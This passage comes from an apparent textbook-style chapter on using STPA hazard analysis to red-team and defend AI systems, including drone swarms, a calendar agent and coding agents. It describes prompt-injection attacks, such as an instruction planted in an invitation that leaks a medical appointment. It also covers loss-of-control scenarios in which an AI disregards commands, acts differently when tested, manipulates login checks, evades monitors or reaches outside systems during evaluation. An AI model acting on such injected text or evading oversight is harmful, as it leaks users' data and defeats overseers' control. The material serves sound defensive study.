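Walsh and colleagues ask whether red or blue won but do not answer. Of red's 21 attacks, 10 (48 per cent) at least partly succeeded. The other 11 failed, either because blue stopped them or because they would not have worked anyway.

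The figures would be more informative if the talk reported how many of the anticipated attacks succeeded. The totals could describe a game in which every anticipated attack failed, which would be an excellent result for blue's analysis, or one in which every anticipated attack at least partly succeeded, which would mean that anticipation was useless. The two examples suggest the first, because the disguise failed against a mitigation that blue had prepared, while the diversion met no mitigation and succeeded, but they don't show how the other 19 attacks turned out.

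The verdict on the patch attack was that someone has to test it, but the totals have no category for undecided attacks. The three outcomes add up to 21, so the patch attack must be counted under one of them, and other attacks may have been just as uncertain. "Partly successful" could mean that an attack would do limited damage or that it might not work, and a blue team would need to respond differently to each.

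The talk lists 20 of the 21 attacks. About five target weaknesses specific to learned models. These include the patch, instructions planted in the physical surroundings, and false alarms that gradually corrupt the memory of the agent's language model. Others interfere with navigation or sensors, for example by blocking satellite positioning so that a drone strays outside its permitted area, or by using mirrors to cause false readings in the laser sensor that helps it avoid collisions. One uses wires less than a millimetre thick to bring a drone down.

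Several attacks exhaust the defenders' limited resources. An attacker could drain a battery, flood the network, or cause two drones to investigate at the same time. An attacker could also send the operator alerts from many drones at once. The system is attractive because one person can supervise a swarm, but this works only while most of the drones have nothing to report.

Two entries depend on the attacker choosing the right conditions. In one, the attacker starts when the drones' sensors are already degraded, and in the other, a drone hits a building in bad weather.

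One attack aims to damage the base's reputation by making the drones' satellite positions drift, but neither team had listed reputation as a loss. Either the loss list was incomplete, or the red team had gone beyond the objectives it chose in the first step. A reviewer should ask which of these happened, because the method's main advantage is supposed to be that every attack traces back to a chosen loss.

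### How much the exercise proves

Walsh and colleagues draw five conclusions, some better supported than others. The best supported is that a red team with black-box knowledge can use Poh's method to identify a system's essential responsibilities and the related unsafe control actions. All five inferred responsibilities appeared in the real design. The evidence for the unsafe control actions is weaker, because the talk compares the teams' losses and hazards but not their full lists of unsafe control actions.

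The modest conclusion that war games help identify which mitigations need further research or testing is also well supported, since the patch attack is enough to show that this can happen. Identifying such mitigations is also a sensible use for an exercise whose outcomes appear to have been decided by discussion, as the talk describes no flights or simulations. *The DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (US Department of War, 2026) recommends a similar war game for identifying and categorising cyber risks early in a system's development. Its version has a leadership team as well as an operational team and an opposing team. The SEI talk doesn't explain who decided whether an attack had worked, which matters because the two sides might judge the same attack differently.

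A third conclusion, that STPA-Sec enables blue teams to anticipate attacks and develop mitigations, is only partly true. Blue anticipated 10 attacks and missed 11, even though it knew the whole design and used the same family of methods as its opponent. Two teams trained in one method are also likely to think similarly, so an opponent with a different approach might have surprised blue more often.

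The remaining two conclusions are about the method's effect on the red team. One is that system theory is an effective framework for directing red-teaming towards high-value losses. The other is that STPA-Sec gives red teams a more complete view of the system and keeps them from concentrating on the AI. The list of attacks is consistent with both, because 20 of the 21 were relevant and most did not target a model. But no red team attempted the task without the method. People asked to attack a swarm of drones would probably think of jamming the radio even without drawing a conceptual architecture, so the breadth of the list may be due as much to the target as to the analysis.

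The overlap between the teams has a similar weakness as evidence. Walsh and colleagues say the hazards matched because hazards do not depend on implementation, which is a good explanation but may not be the only one. The exercise took place within one organisation, and people who share a workplace and a method tend to write similar lists. The talk does not report how many people played, how experienced they were or exactly what the red team knew at the start.

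Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the war game. A useful one would give a second red team the same briefing and time but let it plan in its own way. Judges who did not know which team had proposed each attack could then rate the attacks for relevance and damage, and the organisers could run the disputed ones in a simulator. If the team using STPA-Sec found more attacks like the diversion, in which no component fails, that would be much better evidence for the method than the 21 attacks alone.

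## Turning unsafe control actions into defences

No defender can list every attack in advance, and the blue team in the drone war game missed about half of them. But different attacks often have to cause the same unsafe control action (UCA), so a blue team that makes that action impossible also stops attacks it never thought of.

### From a harmful command to a constraint

The blue team starts by rewriting each unsafe control action (UCA) as a constraint on the controller. Leveson and Thomas list automatic braking during a normal takeoff as a UCA, so the constraint is that the brake computer must not brake during a normal takeoff. If withholding a command is dangerous, the controller must give it, and if giving it late is dangerous, the constraint sets a deadline. In Leveson and Thomas's example, the computer must brake within "TBD" seconds of touchdown, because the designers have not yet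 determined the number. This placeholder is acceptable early in a design, but nobody can test the constraint until someone fills in the number.

The calendar agent's constraints follow in the same way. The language model must not call `send_email` when the message contains details that the recipient should not see, and it must tell every attendee when a change has gone through.

Other constraints apply after a hazard has arisen. If two aircraft come too close, for instance, something must detect this and act to prevent a collision. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a particular solution at this stage, such as a collision-avoidance system, because designers may then overlook a better one.

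### Who enforces it, and with what feedback

A constraint has no effect until some controller is responsible for enforcing it. The blue team chooses that controller and checks that the design gives it the feedback it needs. On the airliner, the flight crew has to switch off the brake computer if it malfunctions, so the computer must report its faults to them. The crew also needs a procedure for switching it off. In one of the handbook's loss scenarios, the crew receives the fault signal but leaves the computer on because their procedures don't include that step.

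We could instruct the calendar agent's model to enforce the privacy constraint, but the constraint exists because the model makes mistakes, and an attacker's text could override the instruction. The user could approve every message, but would have to see the full text and read it carefully. A separate program, or guard, could inspect each email before it reaches the mail service. The guard would need to know who the recipient is, what the message contains and which of those details the recipient may see.

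An enforcer with poor feedback can contribute to an accident. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing but are dangerous in the air, so aircraft software blocks them until it detects a landing, partly from switches that sense weight on the wheels. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The switches did not activate, so the reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This accelerated the aircraft, which hit a highway embankment. An enforcer therefore needs reliable information about the situation, and whoever gave a command needs to know when the enforcer has blocked it.

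### Which defence to prefer

Safety engineers rank the possible defences. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E CHANGE 1* (2023) is a standard for handling hazards from a system's design to its disposal. According to AcqNotes, a website about US defence procurement, the standard's first preference is a design that eliminates the hazard. If that is not feasible, designers should change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe. An older edition, *MIL-STD-882C*, ranks safety devices after design, then warning devices, then procedures and training.

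The next table adapts this order to control actions, with invented defences against the calendar agent's leak.

| Preference | Defence against the leak | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | `list_events` returns times and attendees but no titles or descriptions | The agent cannot tell which event matters more, and a clinic's address among the attendees could still reveal the appointment |
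| Prevent the command | A guard refuses messages that contain details private from the recipient | The guard may misjudge what is private |
| Detect the command in time | The user sees each message a minute before it goes out and can cancel it | The user may not look |
| Limit the damage | The message links to the details, and the user can withdraw access | Bob may already have opened the link |

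The lower a defence is in the table, the more it depends on something working, or someone paying attention, after trouble has started. Leveson and Thomas give an example from 2013, when lithium-ion batteries malfunctioned on aircraft. A ventilation system was supposed to open valves to carry smoke away from the cabin, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the system, so the valves could not move.

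The best options are available only early in design. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 report claiming that designers make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions during concept development. The figure is old and comes from aircraft procurement, but the reasoning applies to software too. For example, removing titles from `list_events` is easy before anyone has built features that use them.

### Designing hazards out of a data centre

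In their March 2026 talk, Comer and Young concentrated on removing hazards by design. Their task was to secure an AI data centre against losses caused by an attacker working for a nation state. They started from the data centre's goals and the losses to avoid, and used these to guide the design. They contrasted this with starting from threats and assessing a design after someone has chosen it.

They first described the steps that the data centre had to carry out, using a generic architecture. They then removed every step and feature it could do without, defined how the remaining controllers had to behave, and repeated the process in more detail. This led to five main decisions:

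- The data centre would run intermittently and tolerate delays.
- It would have fixed software and no networking.
- Its design would be custom-built for a special purpose.
- Only restricted physical inputs could enter.
- As few people as possible would work on site.

Removing the network also removes every command an attacker could have sent over it, including those that exploit undiscovered vulnerabilities. However, fixed software keeps its flaws until someone replaces it, and data has to enter and leave by another route, which makes the restrictions on physical inputs more important. A small staff gives an attacker fewer insiders to recruit, but there are also not as many people to notice something odd. A data centre like this would probably suit long computations better than a chatbot whose users expect an immediate answer.

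Comer and Young say that agreeing on a strategy first saved time and money ("2 days vs 2 months"). They also say the approach made it possible to balance conflicting demands for security and usability, and settled debates about security by considering what users needed. In their view, adding protective measures to a general-purpose design has limited potential. They quote unnamed executives who praised the method.

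All this evidence is their own account. In the slides, they do not explain which work took two days or how they arrived at two months, and they report no attack on the resulting design. They also do not compare it with one that another team produced for the same data centre using a different method. The design decisions are more convincing than the time saving, because a data centre with no network is plainly harder to attack remotely. It is less clear whether STPA was necessary to reach that decision.

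### Two rules for the calendar agent

The calendar agent has to send email, so it cannot be cut off from the outside world. Doshi and colleagues therefore concentrate on preventing unsafe commands. They first identify what each person affected by the agent values, then define a loss for each value. For example, a leak of private information is a loss because the user values privacy, and so is a delay in hearing about changes, because the other attendees value timely communication.

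Doshi and colleagues use these losses to derive the two requirements behind the earlier context tables, one on privacy and one on notifying attendees. A person can understand these requirements, but a program cannot check whether a notice contains only "essential" details or goes out "promptly". They therefore refine each requirement into a rule that a program can apply.

The first rule restricts the flow of data. Details of an event are private from everyone who does not attend it, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and an email sent with `send_email` must not contain data that is private from its recipient. Bob does not attend the medical appointment, so the rule keeps its details from him whatever the appointment is titled. The guard can apply the rule without determining what the appointment is for, whereas a second language model checking the emails would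 have to infer this and might get it wrong.

The second rule requires each call to `update_event` to be followed directly by one call to `send_email` for every attendee. The context tables show that if `update_event` returns an error, the rule still requires the agent to announce a change that did not happen, which is one of the UCAs. The blue team would need to limit the rule to successful updates. It should check every rule against the UCA list, because a rule that prevents one UCA can require another.

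### One defence against many attacks

The appointment details could reach Bob because an outsider planted an instruction in an invitation, someone altered the agent's standing instructions, or the model made a mistake. In each case the model has to email Bob about an event he does not attend, so a guard that enforces the data-flow rule blocks the message. The false display name from the earlier example also fails, because the rule depends on attendance and "Dr Hale" is not an attendee. A filter that searched invitations for suspicious instructions would stop only the planted instruction, and an attacker could get past it by rewording the instruction.

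A blue team should therefore compare defences by how many loss scenarios each one breaks. The guard breaks four of these scenarios and the filter at most one. The guard is also likely to last longer, because attackers will keep finding new ways to mislead the model, but the email will still have to pass through the same point. However, the guard cannot stop attacks that act after the check or need no email.

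A defence that covers many scenarios can also become the only defence. Leveson and Thomas describe an analysis of automated vehicles that carried large aircraft parts around a factory. If the operator did not see somebody in the way, only the vehicle's safety scanners could prevent a collision. Workers elsewhere in the company had already bypassed malfunctioning scanners because work was falling behind schedule. The next operator would have had no warning that the scanners were off.

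The analysts proposed lights or a sound to warn people whenever the scanners were off. They also considered motors that could sense resistance and stop. A vehicle with these motors might still get too close to a worker, but it would not keep pushing at full force. The motors are valuable because they do not rely on the scanners.

### Block, require, allow or ask

Doshi and colleagues propose four ways to enforce rules on tool calls.

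| Enforcement | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The guard refuses the call | Private details may not go into an email to someone who should not see them |
| Require | The call has to take place | Every attendee gets an email after a change |
| Allow | The call goes ahead without the user's approval | The first notice to each attendee after a change |
| Ask | The user decides | The email would include private information |

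The division is meant to limit approval requests to decisions that could lead to a loss, so that users don't approve them out of habit. Doshi and colleagues plan to measure its effect on notification fatigue.

Under this proposal, a guard independent of the agent intercepts each call, so that the agent cannot bypass the rules. Blocking a call is straightforward, but requiring one is harder, because a guard that can only refuse calls cannot make the model write an email. The guard could refuse all other calls until the model has notified everyone, or it could send a standard notice itself. To send the notice, the guard would need its own access to the mail service, which would make it another controller that an attacker could misuse.

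### What the Alloy check covered

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Its analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set length for one that breaks a stated property. Their model represented tools, execution steps and messages, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. They defined a leak as private data reaching a tool that was not authorised to receive it.

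Without the rules in place, the analyser quickly found sequences that broke them, including one that put private data in an external email. With the rules and steps such as user confirmation in place, it found no violation. It also confirmed that the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants without leaking anything. This matters because a system that blocked every email would also pass a test for leaks.

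The check covers only sequences up to a chosen length, so it cannot rule out a leak that takes more steps. Doshi and colleagues do not state the limit they used. They checked an abstract model in which the labels are correct and every call goes through the rules, with no language model or real email involved. When the paper appeared in January 2026, the policy engine that would intercept calls in a working agent had not yet been built. The result is good evidence that the rules are consistent enough to work together, but it does not show that any deployed agent is safe.

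### Correct labels and lost usefulness

A guard can enforce the data-flow rule only if it has a record of where information came from and who may see it. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface in which tool descriptions are minimal and optional. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring labels for what each tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A guard could then block confidential data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world, and prompt the user when a label reads "unsure".

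This moves much of the risk from the model to the labels. If a tool labels medical records as public, the guard will let them through every time. Doshi and colleagues consider labels from a company's own tools fairly trustworthy, but suggest that other tools may need to come from trusted vendors or be certified. The labels are an obvious target for a red team, because changing one could be easier than misleading the model and would work more reliably.

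Even correct labels can make the agent less useful. The model has to read the whole calendar to find a clash, so anything it writes afterwards might derive from the medical appointment. The most cautious policy that Doshi and colleagues mention would block all email after a call to `list_events`. But the second rule requires an email after every change, so an agent under both rules could find the clash but could not move the meeting without breaking one of them.

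Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, or allowing only messages that follow an approved template. A template would work well for simple notices, such as "Your meeting has moved to three o'clock", because it leaves the model little room to disclose anything. But it would also prevent the agent from negotiating a new time. Doshi and colleagues accept such losses in exchange for stronger assurance, and say that some high-stakes settings may be unsuitable for agents.

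### A monitor for insulin commands

Whether an insulin dose is safe depends on how the patient's body will respond, so it cannot be determined from labels. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) used context rules to judge insulin commands while the system was running. The work came from Alemzadeh's group, which used rules of the same form a year later to time its attacks on OpenPilot.

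An artificial pancreas measures a patient's blood glucose, calculates a dose of insulin and delivers it through a pump. The two hazards are too much insulin and too little. Zhou and colleagues wrote 12 rules for when the controller may reduce, increase, stop or maintain the dose. Eleven prohibit a command in a stated context, and one requires the pump to stop when glucose falls too low. For example, one rule prohibits reducing the dose if glucose is above its target and rising while the insulin still active in the body is below a threshold and falling.

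An analyst can write the form of these rules, but the right thresholds differ between patients. Zhou and colleagues therefore injected faults into simulated systems and used the runs that ended in a hazard to calculate thresholds for each patient. The resulting monitor checks every command before it reaches the pump. If a command breaks a rule, the monitor either stops the insulin or gives the maximum dose instead, depending on the hazard it predicts.

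They tested the monitor with two controllers, each connected to a different patient simulator, Glucosym or UVA-Padova. Each simulator had ten patients and 8,820 runs with injected faults, and each run covered about 12 hours without food or exercise. With no monitor, 33.9 per cent of runs ended in a hazard on Glucosym and 39.3 per cent on UVA-Padova.

The table compares the monitor with three alternatives that used the same corrections. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of hazards detected, and 1 is a perfect score.

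| Monitor | F1, Glucosym | F1, UVA-Padova | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context rules with learned thresholds | 0.97 | 0.98 | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 0.81 | 0.62 | 40.3% | 227 |
| Neural network | 0.86 | 0.67 | 39.0% | 177 |
| Prediction from a model of glucose levels | 0.73 | 0.96 | 4.3% | 123 |

The decision tree missed less than one per cent of hazards, but it raised false alarms in 56 per cent of the hazard-free runs on Glucosym and in nearly all of them on UVA-Padova. Each false alarm led to an unnecessary change of dose, and some of these changes harmed simulated patients who had been in no danger. A blue team that measured only how many hazards the defence detected would have missed this problem.

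The context rules gave fewer false alarms, though still enough for a patient to notice. Zhou and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of about one per cent or less when counting each five-minute step, but 12 and 10 per cent on the two simulators when counting whole runs. The learned thresholds also helped a good deal, since the same rules scored 0.84 and 0.87 without them.

The monitor gave about two hours' warning on average and missed very few hazards, yet it prevented only 54 per cent of them. Zhou and colleagues partly attribute this to the pump, which can add insulin but cannot remove it. The monitor had good feedback but no command that could correct an overdose, and better detection would not have added one.

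Attack data also improved the defence. With thresholds learned from fault-free runs, the monitor gave no alert in 9 per cent of the hazardous simulations. Adding data from injected faults improved early detection by 11.3 per cent. A red team can therefore give the blue team recorded attacks to help set the thresholds, as well as a list of weaknesses.

The results depend on the glucose readings being correct. An attacker who falsified them would mislead both the controller and the monitor, just as false distance readings undermined OpenPilot's emergency braking. Zhou and colleagues suggest combining their monitor with existing methods for checking sensors. They also trained and tested the monitor on the same kinds of fault, so its scores are little evidence of how well it would detect a new kind introduced by an attacker.

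### Every defence changes the diagram

A guard on the calendar agent's email is a new controller between the model and the mail service. It can pass a message, refuse it or refer it to the user. Passing is unsafe if a label is wrong, refusing is unsafe if an attendee needs the message, and referring is unsafe if the user answers too late.

The red team can use the new UCAs to find new attacks. Suppose the guard refuses any message that contains the title of an event the recipient does not attend. An outsider who knows the title of Bob's meeting could send the user an invitation to a different event with the same title. Bob does not attend the outsider's event, so the guard might treat the title as private from him and refuse every notice about his own meeting. This attack was not possible before the blue team added the guard, and repeating the old tests would not reveal it.

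The same effect occurs in aircraft brakes. Leveson and Thomas point out that the measured wheel speed may briefly reach zero while the anti-skid function is working. The automatic brake computer could then register the aircraft as stopped and fail to brake. The anti-skid function might also treat slow taxiing as a skid and release the brakes, so the engineers have to add a constraint against this.

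For this reason, Leveson and Thomas require a hazard analysis for every planned change. The analyst can build on the existing analysis each time, because every constraint traces back to a UCA and every UCA to a hazard. After adding the guard, the analyst draws its commands and feedback, lists its UCAs, and reviews the existing entries that involve email. If the guard reads the attendee list, the analyst also has to reconsider who can change that list, even though the list itself hasn't changed.

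The red team then tests the repaired system. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, describe a large example using an Nvidia agent that researches a topic and writes a report. They recorded 2,596 runs of security attacks without defences and 2,600 with them. For attacks meant to produce harmful content, they recorded 2,200 runs in each condition. They also included several hundred runs with no attack, which can show a blue team whether its defences interfere with ordinary work.

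The team should make the same comparison for the calendar agent, on a smaller scale. By the earlier formula, if the planted invitation causes no leak in 60 runs after the repair, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the attack now works less than 5 per cent of the time. The team should also use the ordinary runs to check that Bob still receives his notices. The red team then needs time to attack the guard, using the revised diagram, since an adversary whose old attack is blocked will look for a way round the new defence.

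## Including the developer and the test in the diagram

Suppose the red team finds a way around the calendar agent's new guard on the Friday before a Monday release. Someone at the company has to decide whether to postpone it. That person gives commands to the engineers and relies on their reports, so the decision is also part of a control loop, one level above a diagram that contains only the agent and its user.

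### Where to draw the boundary

Managers at an AI developer decide when to release a model, how much time the red team gets and when to remove a safeguard. Incident responders can withdraw a product, and regulators can demand reports. Any of them can give an unsafe command or fail to give a necessary one. An analyst who leaves them out of the diagram will look only at the agent and its guard for the cause of a leak, even if a manager caused it by releasing the guard untested.

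STPA analysts generally draw the system boundary around whatever the stakeholders have some control over. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) draws it around an entire developer, a generic company that uses an AI agent to write code for its own systems. The paper defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes in time to prevent serious harm.

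The choice of boundary also affects which losses the analysis includes. Carlucci and colleagues list six, all from the company's point of view: intellectual property, ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over the company's code and infrastructure. They treat loss of life as a loss to society, which is outside their boundary. This keeps the analysis manageable, but a company that used the list unchanged would count harm to outsiders only if it damaged the company's reputation, revenue or legal standing. A developer whose products or tests can reach outsiders needs a wider list.

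### Commands with nobody named to give them

Carlucci and colleagues did not have a real developer's control structure, so they pieced one together from published safety frameworks, reports on particular models, and laws. They analysed it with System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which comes from the earlier MIT thesis on finding hazards before a design exists. For each of 21 commands, they recorded who gives it, what it acts on and what feedback that person or program receives, and marked anything the documents left out. The table shows four of the 21.

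| Command | Who gives it | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject a change to the code | A human reviewer | The change, an AI reviewer's comments, automated test results |
| Allow temporary internal use of a model before its full audit | An executive safety officer | None stated |
| Pause or restrict a model if confidence in it drops | Nobody named | None stated |
| Report a safety incident to the regulator within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Nobody named | The incident itself |

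The documents describe code review and automated monitoring in much more detail than decisions near the top of the company. They name several safeguards, such as the list of commands an agent may run without approval, but not who updates the rules behind those safeguards.

Carlucci and colleagues conclude that the documents name someone who can expand a model's use but nobody who can reduce it. Their own list weakens this conclusion slightly, because it assigns the executive safety officer "scaling decisions" that include restricting deployment. The remaining gap is serious, since no document names the person who must act when a model already in use starts to look unsafe.

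Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have the role even if its public documents omit it. A red team inside the company could check quickly by asking several managers separately who has the authority to pause a model at three in the morning. If their answers differ, the company has a problem even if its documents assign the role to someone.

### A release approved on old results

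The second row of the table suggests an organisational UCA in which the safety officer authorises a model's use when the test results describe an earlier version. Carlucci and colleagues do not list this UCA, but it leads to one of their hazards, in which safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do.

For example, a company tests a model in March and trains it further in April. In May the officer approves the new version after reading the March report. The report is accurate and the officer follows the procedure, but the officer's process model is two months out of date.

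To test for this, the red team can prepare a release file containing the new model's details and a genuine report on the old one, then submit it through the usual channel with a normal deadline. Someone senior to the officer has to agree to the exercise beforehand, and the engineers have to block the actual release so an approval has no effect. The team records whether anyone asks which version the report describes, whether the officer approves the file, and whether the release software would have accepted the approval. It also submits a file in which the versions match, because otherwise an officer who refuses everything would pass.

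Several causes could lead to the same approval, and each needs a different variation of the exercise and a different repair.

| Cause | What the red team changes | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The report does not identify the version | Leaves the version number out | Require an identifier in every report |
| The officer does not compare the versions | Puts the two numbers on different pages | Have the release software compare them |
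| The officer notices, but a delay would be expensive | Brings the launch date closer | Let someone with no stake in the launch postpone it |
| Someone substitutes an old report deliberately | Resubmits a report that passed | Send results to the release software directly from the test system |

Only the last row requires an adversary. If the release software compared version numbers, it would prevent some of the approvals in the first three rows, but it would not stop the saboteur if they could also alter the number in the report.

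The officer will remember the exercise, so the team cannot repeat it the way it would repeat a test of a language model. One refusal is weak evidence of what the officer would do during a busier week.

### Stopping an agent too late

Carlucci and colleagues also applied STPA to a smaller part of the company. Their diagram has a safety and security team at the top, followed by a software engineer, the coding agent and the company's code. In the UCA they discuss most closely, the safety team shuts down the agent only after it has produced something harmful. The team may have recognised the danger immediately and then waited for permission, or the warning may have spent too long in a queue.

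Public sources describe a human review about 30 minutes after an agent finishes its work. Such a review can catch a harmful change before it spreads further, but it cannot stop anything the agent does during the session. Even a quick shutdown may not be enough if other software is already using the agent's code, or if the agent has started programs that continue without it. A red team that tests a shutdown command should therefore measure the time from the first warning until the last harmful process ends, rather than rely on a screen that shows the agent as stopped.

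Carlucci and colleagues generated about 250 loss scenarios with help from a language model, checked them, and then grouped them into 35 general ones, again with a model's help. Some involve faulty connections or unclear warnings. Others involve mistakes common in workplaces, such as when staff assume that another team is dealing with a problem or stop reacting to alarms that have always proved false.

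They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for harm that builds up through ordinary work without a clearly unsafe command. Over several months, engineers might grant exceptions to the agent's restrictions and delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while the amount of code grows but the number of reviewers does not. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard. The company may also replace the model overnight and keep the monitors it adjusted for the old one.

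A one-day red team exercise could easily miss this gradual weakening. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking figures such as the number and age of exceptions, the volume of AI-written code per reviewer, and the time between an alert and a response. FRAM assumes everyone is doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

None of these findings comes from observing a company at work. Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice, and they did not rank them, because that would require incident records and other internal data. They accept that different analysts could have drawn a different diagram from the same documents.

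### One controller and one AI system

By contrast, a slightly earlier study kept the diagram as small as possible. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) modelled a single loop in which people operate a system that contains AI. To give analysts a list of prompts for the fourth step of STPA, they asked how AI could cause each part of the loop to go wrong.

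| Part of the loop | Examples of causes |
|---|---|
| The operators' decisions | They have no clear limits to enforce, depend too heavily on the system to switch it off, or cannot act as fast as it does |
| The operators' process model | They misjudge what the AI can do, do not know that it behaves differently during tests, or miss a change in its surroundings |
| The system containing the AI | The AI disregards a command because it has other goals or ranks its goals differently from its designers |
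| The channel for commands | The AI manipulates the login check so that a genuine operator appears to be an impostor |

Barrett and colleagues describe a case where the AI ignores a command because obeying it would create a hazard. The operator is at fault, and forcing the AI to comply would make matters worse. An analyst who treated every refusal as a loss of control would choose the wrong fix in this case.

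They also warn that operators may relax a safeguard because no accident has happened, even though the safeguard may be what prevented one. A blue team could make the same mistake by removing a filter after months without a successful attack. Before removing it, the team could repeat the old attacks in a test environment with the filter switched off.

The study covers only systems in operation. It leaves out design and training, interactions between several AI agents, and people who deliberately subvert control. Managers and regulators appear only as a possible source of the operators' limits. Barrett and colleagues tried their table on one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found it straightforward to use, and many of its rows applied. But they wrote the table themselves and did not compare it with another framework.

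The two studies agree that slow responses and outdated beliefs can cause people to lose control. Their agreement is weaker support than two independent findings would be, because they apply the same theory and share an author, Sean Fillingham. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) had also applied STPA, on paper, to an AI company's internal deployment, and recommended further work on the method's costs and benefits.

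### The test as a system with its own hazards

A red team that tested the calendar agent with a working email account and a real colleague's address could cause the leak it was looking for. Repeating the test 300 times might send Bob 300 messages about someone's medical appointment. The test needs an invented user and a mail service that doesn't deliver messages, and the team has to check that both are in place before starting.

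In *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, Montes (2016) developed a way to analyse such hazards for the US Air Force. Developmental testing comes between designing an aircraft and putting it into service. Montes argues that it aims both to find out whether the product is safe and to make sure the test itself is safe. He proposes analysing the "system during test", which includes the product, usually called the "system under test", and the instruments, control room, airspace, staff and procedures that testers add.

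Ideally, the designers give the testers their control structure and hazard analysis. The testers add everything that exists only for the test, agree on the accidents and hazards that matter, and look for UCAs among the new commands. They also reconsider the designers' UCAs, since a command that is safe in service may be unsafe during a test. They redesign the test to remove hazards where they can. For each remaining hazard, they write procedures to prevent it, respond if it arises, and limit the damage if an accident follows.

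Montes tried this on a project at the Air Force's Test Pilot School, where students were testing software that flew one aircraft in formation with another. The software's aircraft carried two pilots: an evaluator, who set up each manoeuvre and switched the software on, and a safety pilot, who could take over instantly by touching the flight controls. Neither pilot would be on board in service, so the test had a safeguard that the eventual product would lack. Even if the safety pilot prevented a collision during a test, the designers would still need a way to prevent it without that pilot.

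The analysis also found that the pilot of the lead aircraft could press a button to request a new formation but got no feedback in the cockpit on whether the other aircraft had received the request. Montes's plan therefore had the pilot confirm each request with the other crew. One control panel also made it hard to see whether someone had entered three or four digits for the height difference between the aircraft, so the evaluator had to read every new setting aloud.

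### Comparing the two safety plans

The students wrote a traditional safety plan for the same project. Montes did not read its safety measures until he had finished his own.

| | Traditional plan | STPA plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 1: mid-air collision | 4: too close to another aircraft, too close to the ground, loss of stable flight, leaving the test area |
| Unsafe control actions | Not part of the method | 392 |
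| Numbered preventive procedures | 13 | 46 |
| Responses to a hazard | 1: follow the emergency procedures | 8 |

The counts exaggerate the difference. The STPA plan split the traditional plan's paragraphs on training and briefings into separate numbered items, and some procedures appear word for word in both. Montes also devised the method and wanted to show that it worked. His plan was a demonstration for the thesis, so the comparison cannot show that the extra procedures would have prevented an accident.

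The content of the plans is better evidence. The traditional plan, as Montes reproduces it, has no procedure for keeping the aircraft inside the test area. His keeps planned routes away from the boundaries and requires the lead pilot to keep the formation at least five nautical miles inside them. It also prohibits relying on the autonomous software or the automatic collision-avoidance system to keep the aircraft apart.

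Montes also reviewed several hundred older hazard worksheets at Edwards Air Force Base. Only 40 per cent described a hazard in STAMP's sense, and the others named an accident or one of its specific causes. A plan that lists "mid-air collision" as the hazard gives little guidance for the time between normal flight and the crash. It is more useful to list the hazard as aircraft flying too close together, because someone can still act at that point.

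The base had learned a related lesson from a fatal F-22 accident in 2009, during a test that required a steep dive. Testers first limited the angle of dives. They later replaced the limit with a measure called Time Safety Margin, the number of seconds left before an aircraft can no longer pull out in time to avoid the ground. They can calculate it for every planned manoeuvre and display it during the flight, so the crew can see how long they have to stop the manoeuvre, which the dive angle alone does not show.

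### When an AI evaluation reaches outsiders

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that AI models under evaluation had reached real organisations because tests were misconfigured. Meta disclosed a case in August. The example below applies Montes's method to a generic evaluation of this kind and is not meant to reconstruct what happened at either company.

The tester gives a model a task to perform on practice systems and starts the run. The model then sends its own commands to whatever computers it can reach. The tester's command is safe only if all of those computers belong to the test. This gives two UCAs:

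- The tester starts a run when the model can reach systems whose owners have not agreed to take part.
- The tester does not stop a run when the model has begun to act on such a system.

To avoid both, the tester needs to know which systems the model can reach and which it is acting on. If the only feedback is a score at the end, the tester may not be able to tell whether a run has left the test. The model may be misinformed too, because its instructions describe everything it finds as part of the exercise. It could then do what the tester asked and still harm someone outside the exercise.

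| Who | Could they stop the run? | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The tester | Yes | That the model is acting outside the agreed systems |
| The staff who run the test computers | Yes, by disconnecting them | That the activity is not a normal part of the test |
| The outside organisation | No, it can only protect its own systems | That the activity comes from a test, and whom to call |
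| The model | It could stop acting, but might not | That the system does not belong to the test |

The outside organisation might notice the problem before the tester does, but it has no authority over the test and must rely on the tester to stop it. A telephone number that outsiders can find would let the organisation alert someone who can stop every run.

Several measures in the flight plan have close equivalents in model testing. Before a run, someone other than the engineer who configured the test could compare the systems the model can reach with the list of those it is allowed to use. During the run, a separate program could check each connection against the same list and halt the test if it finds one that isn't allowed. The testers should not rely on the model to recognise the boundary, for the same reason that the pilots did not rely on the software to keep its distance.

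Time margins are also useful. Suppose a model could do damage two minutes after first contacting an outside system. If an alert takes one minute to appear and a person takes five to decide, the run will end too late, whereas an automatic stop within ten seconds would leave a wide margin.

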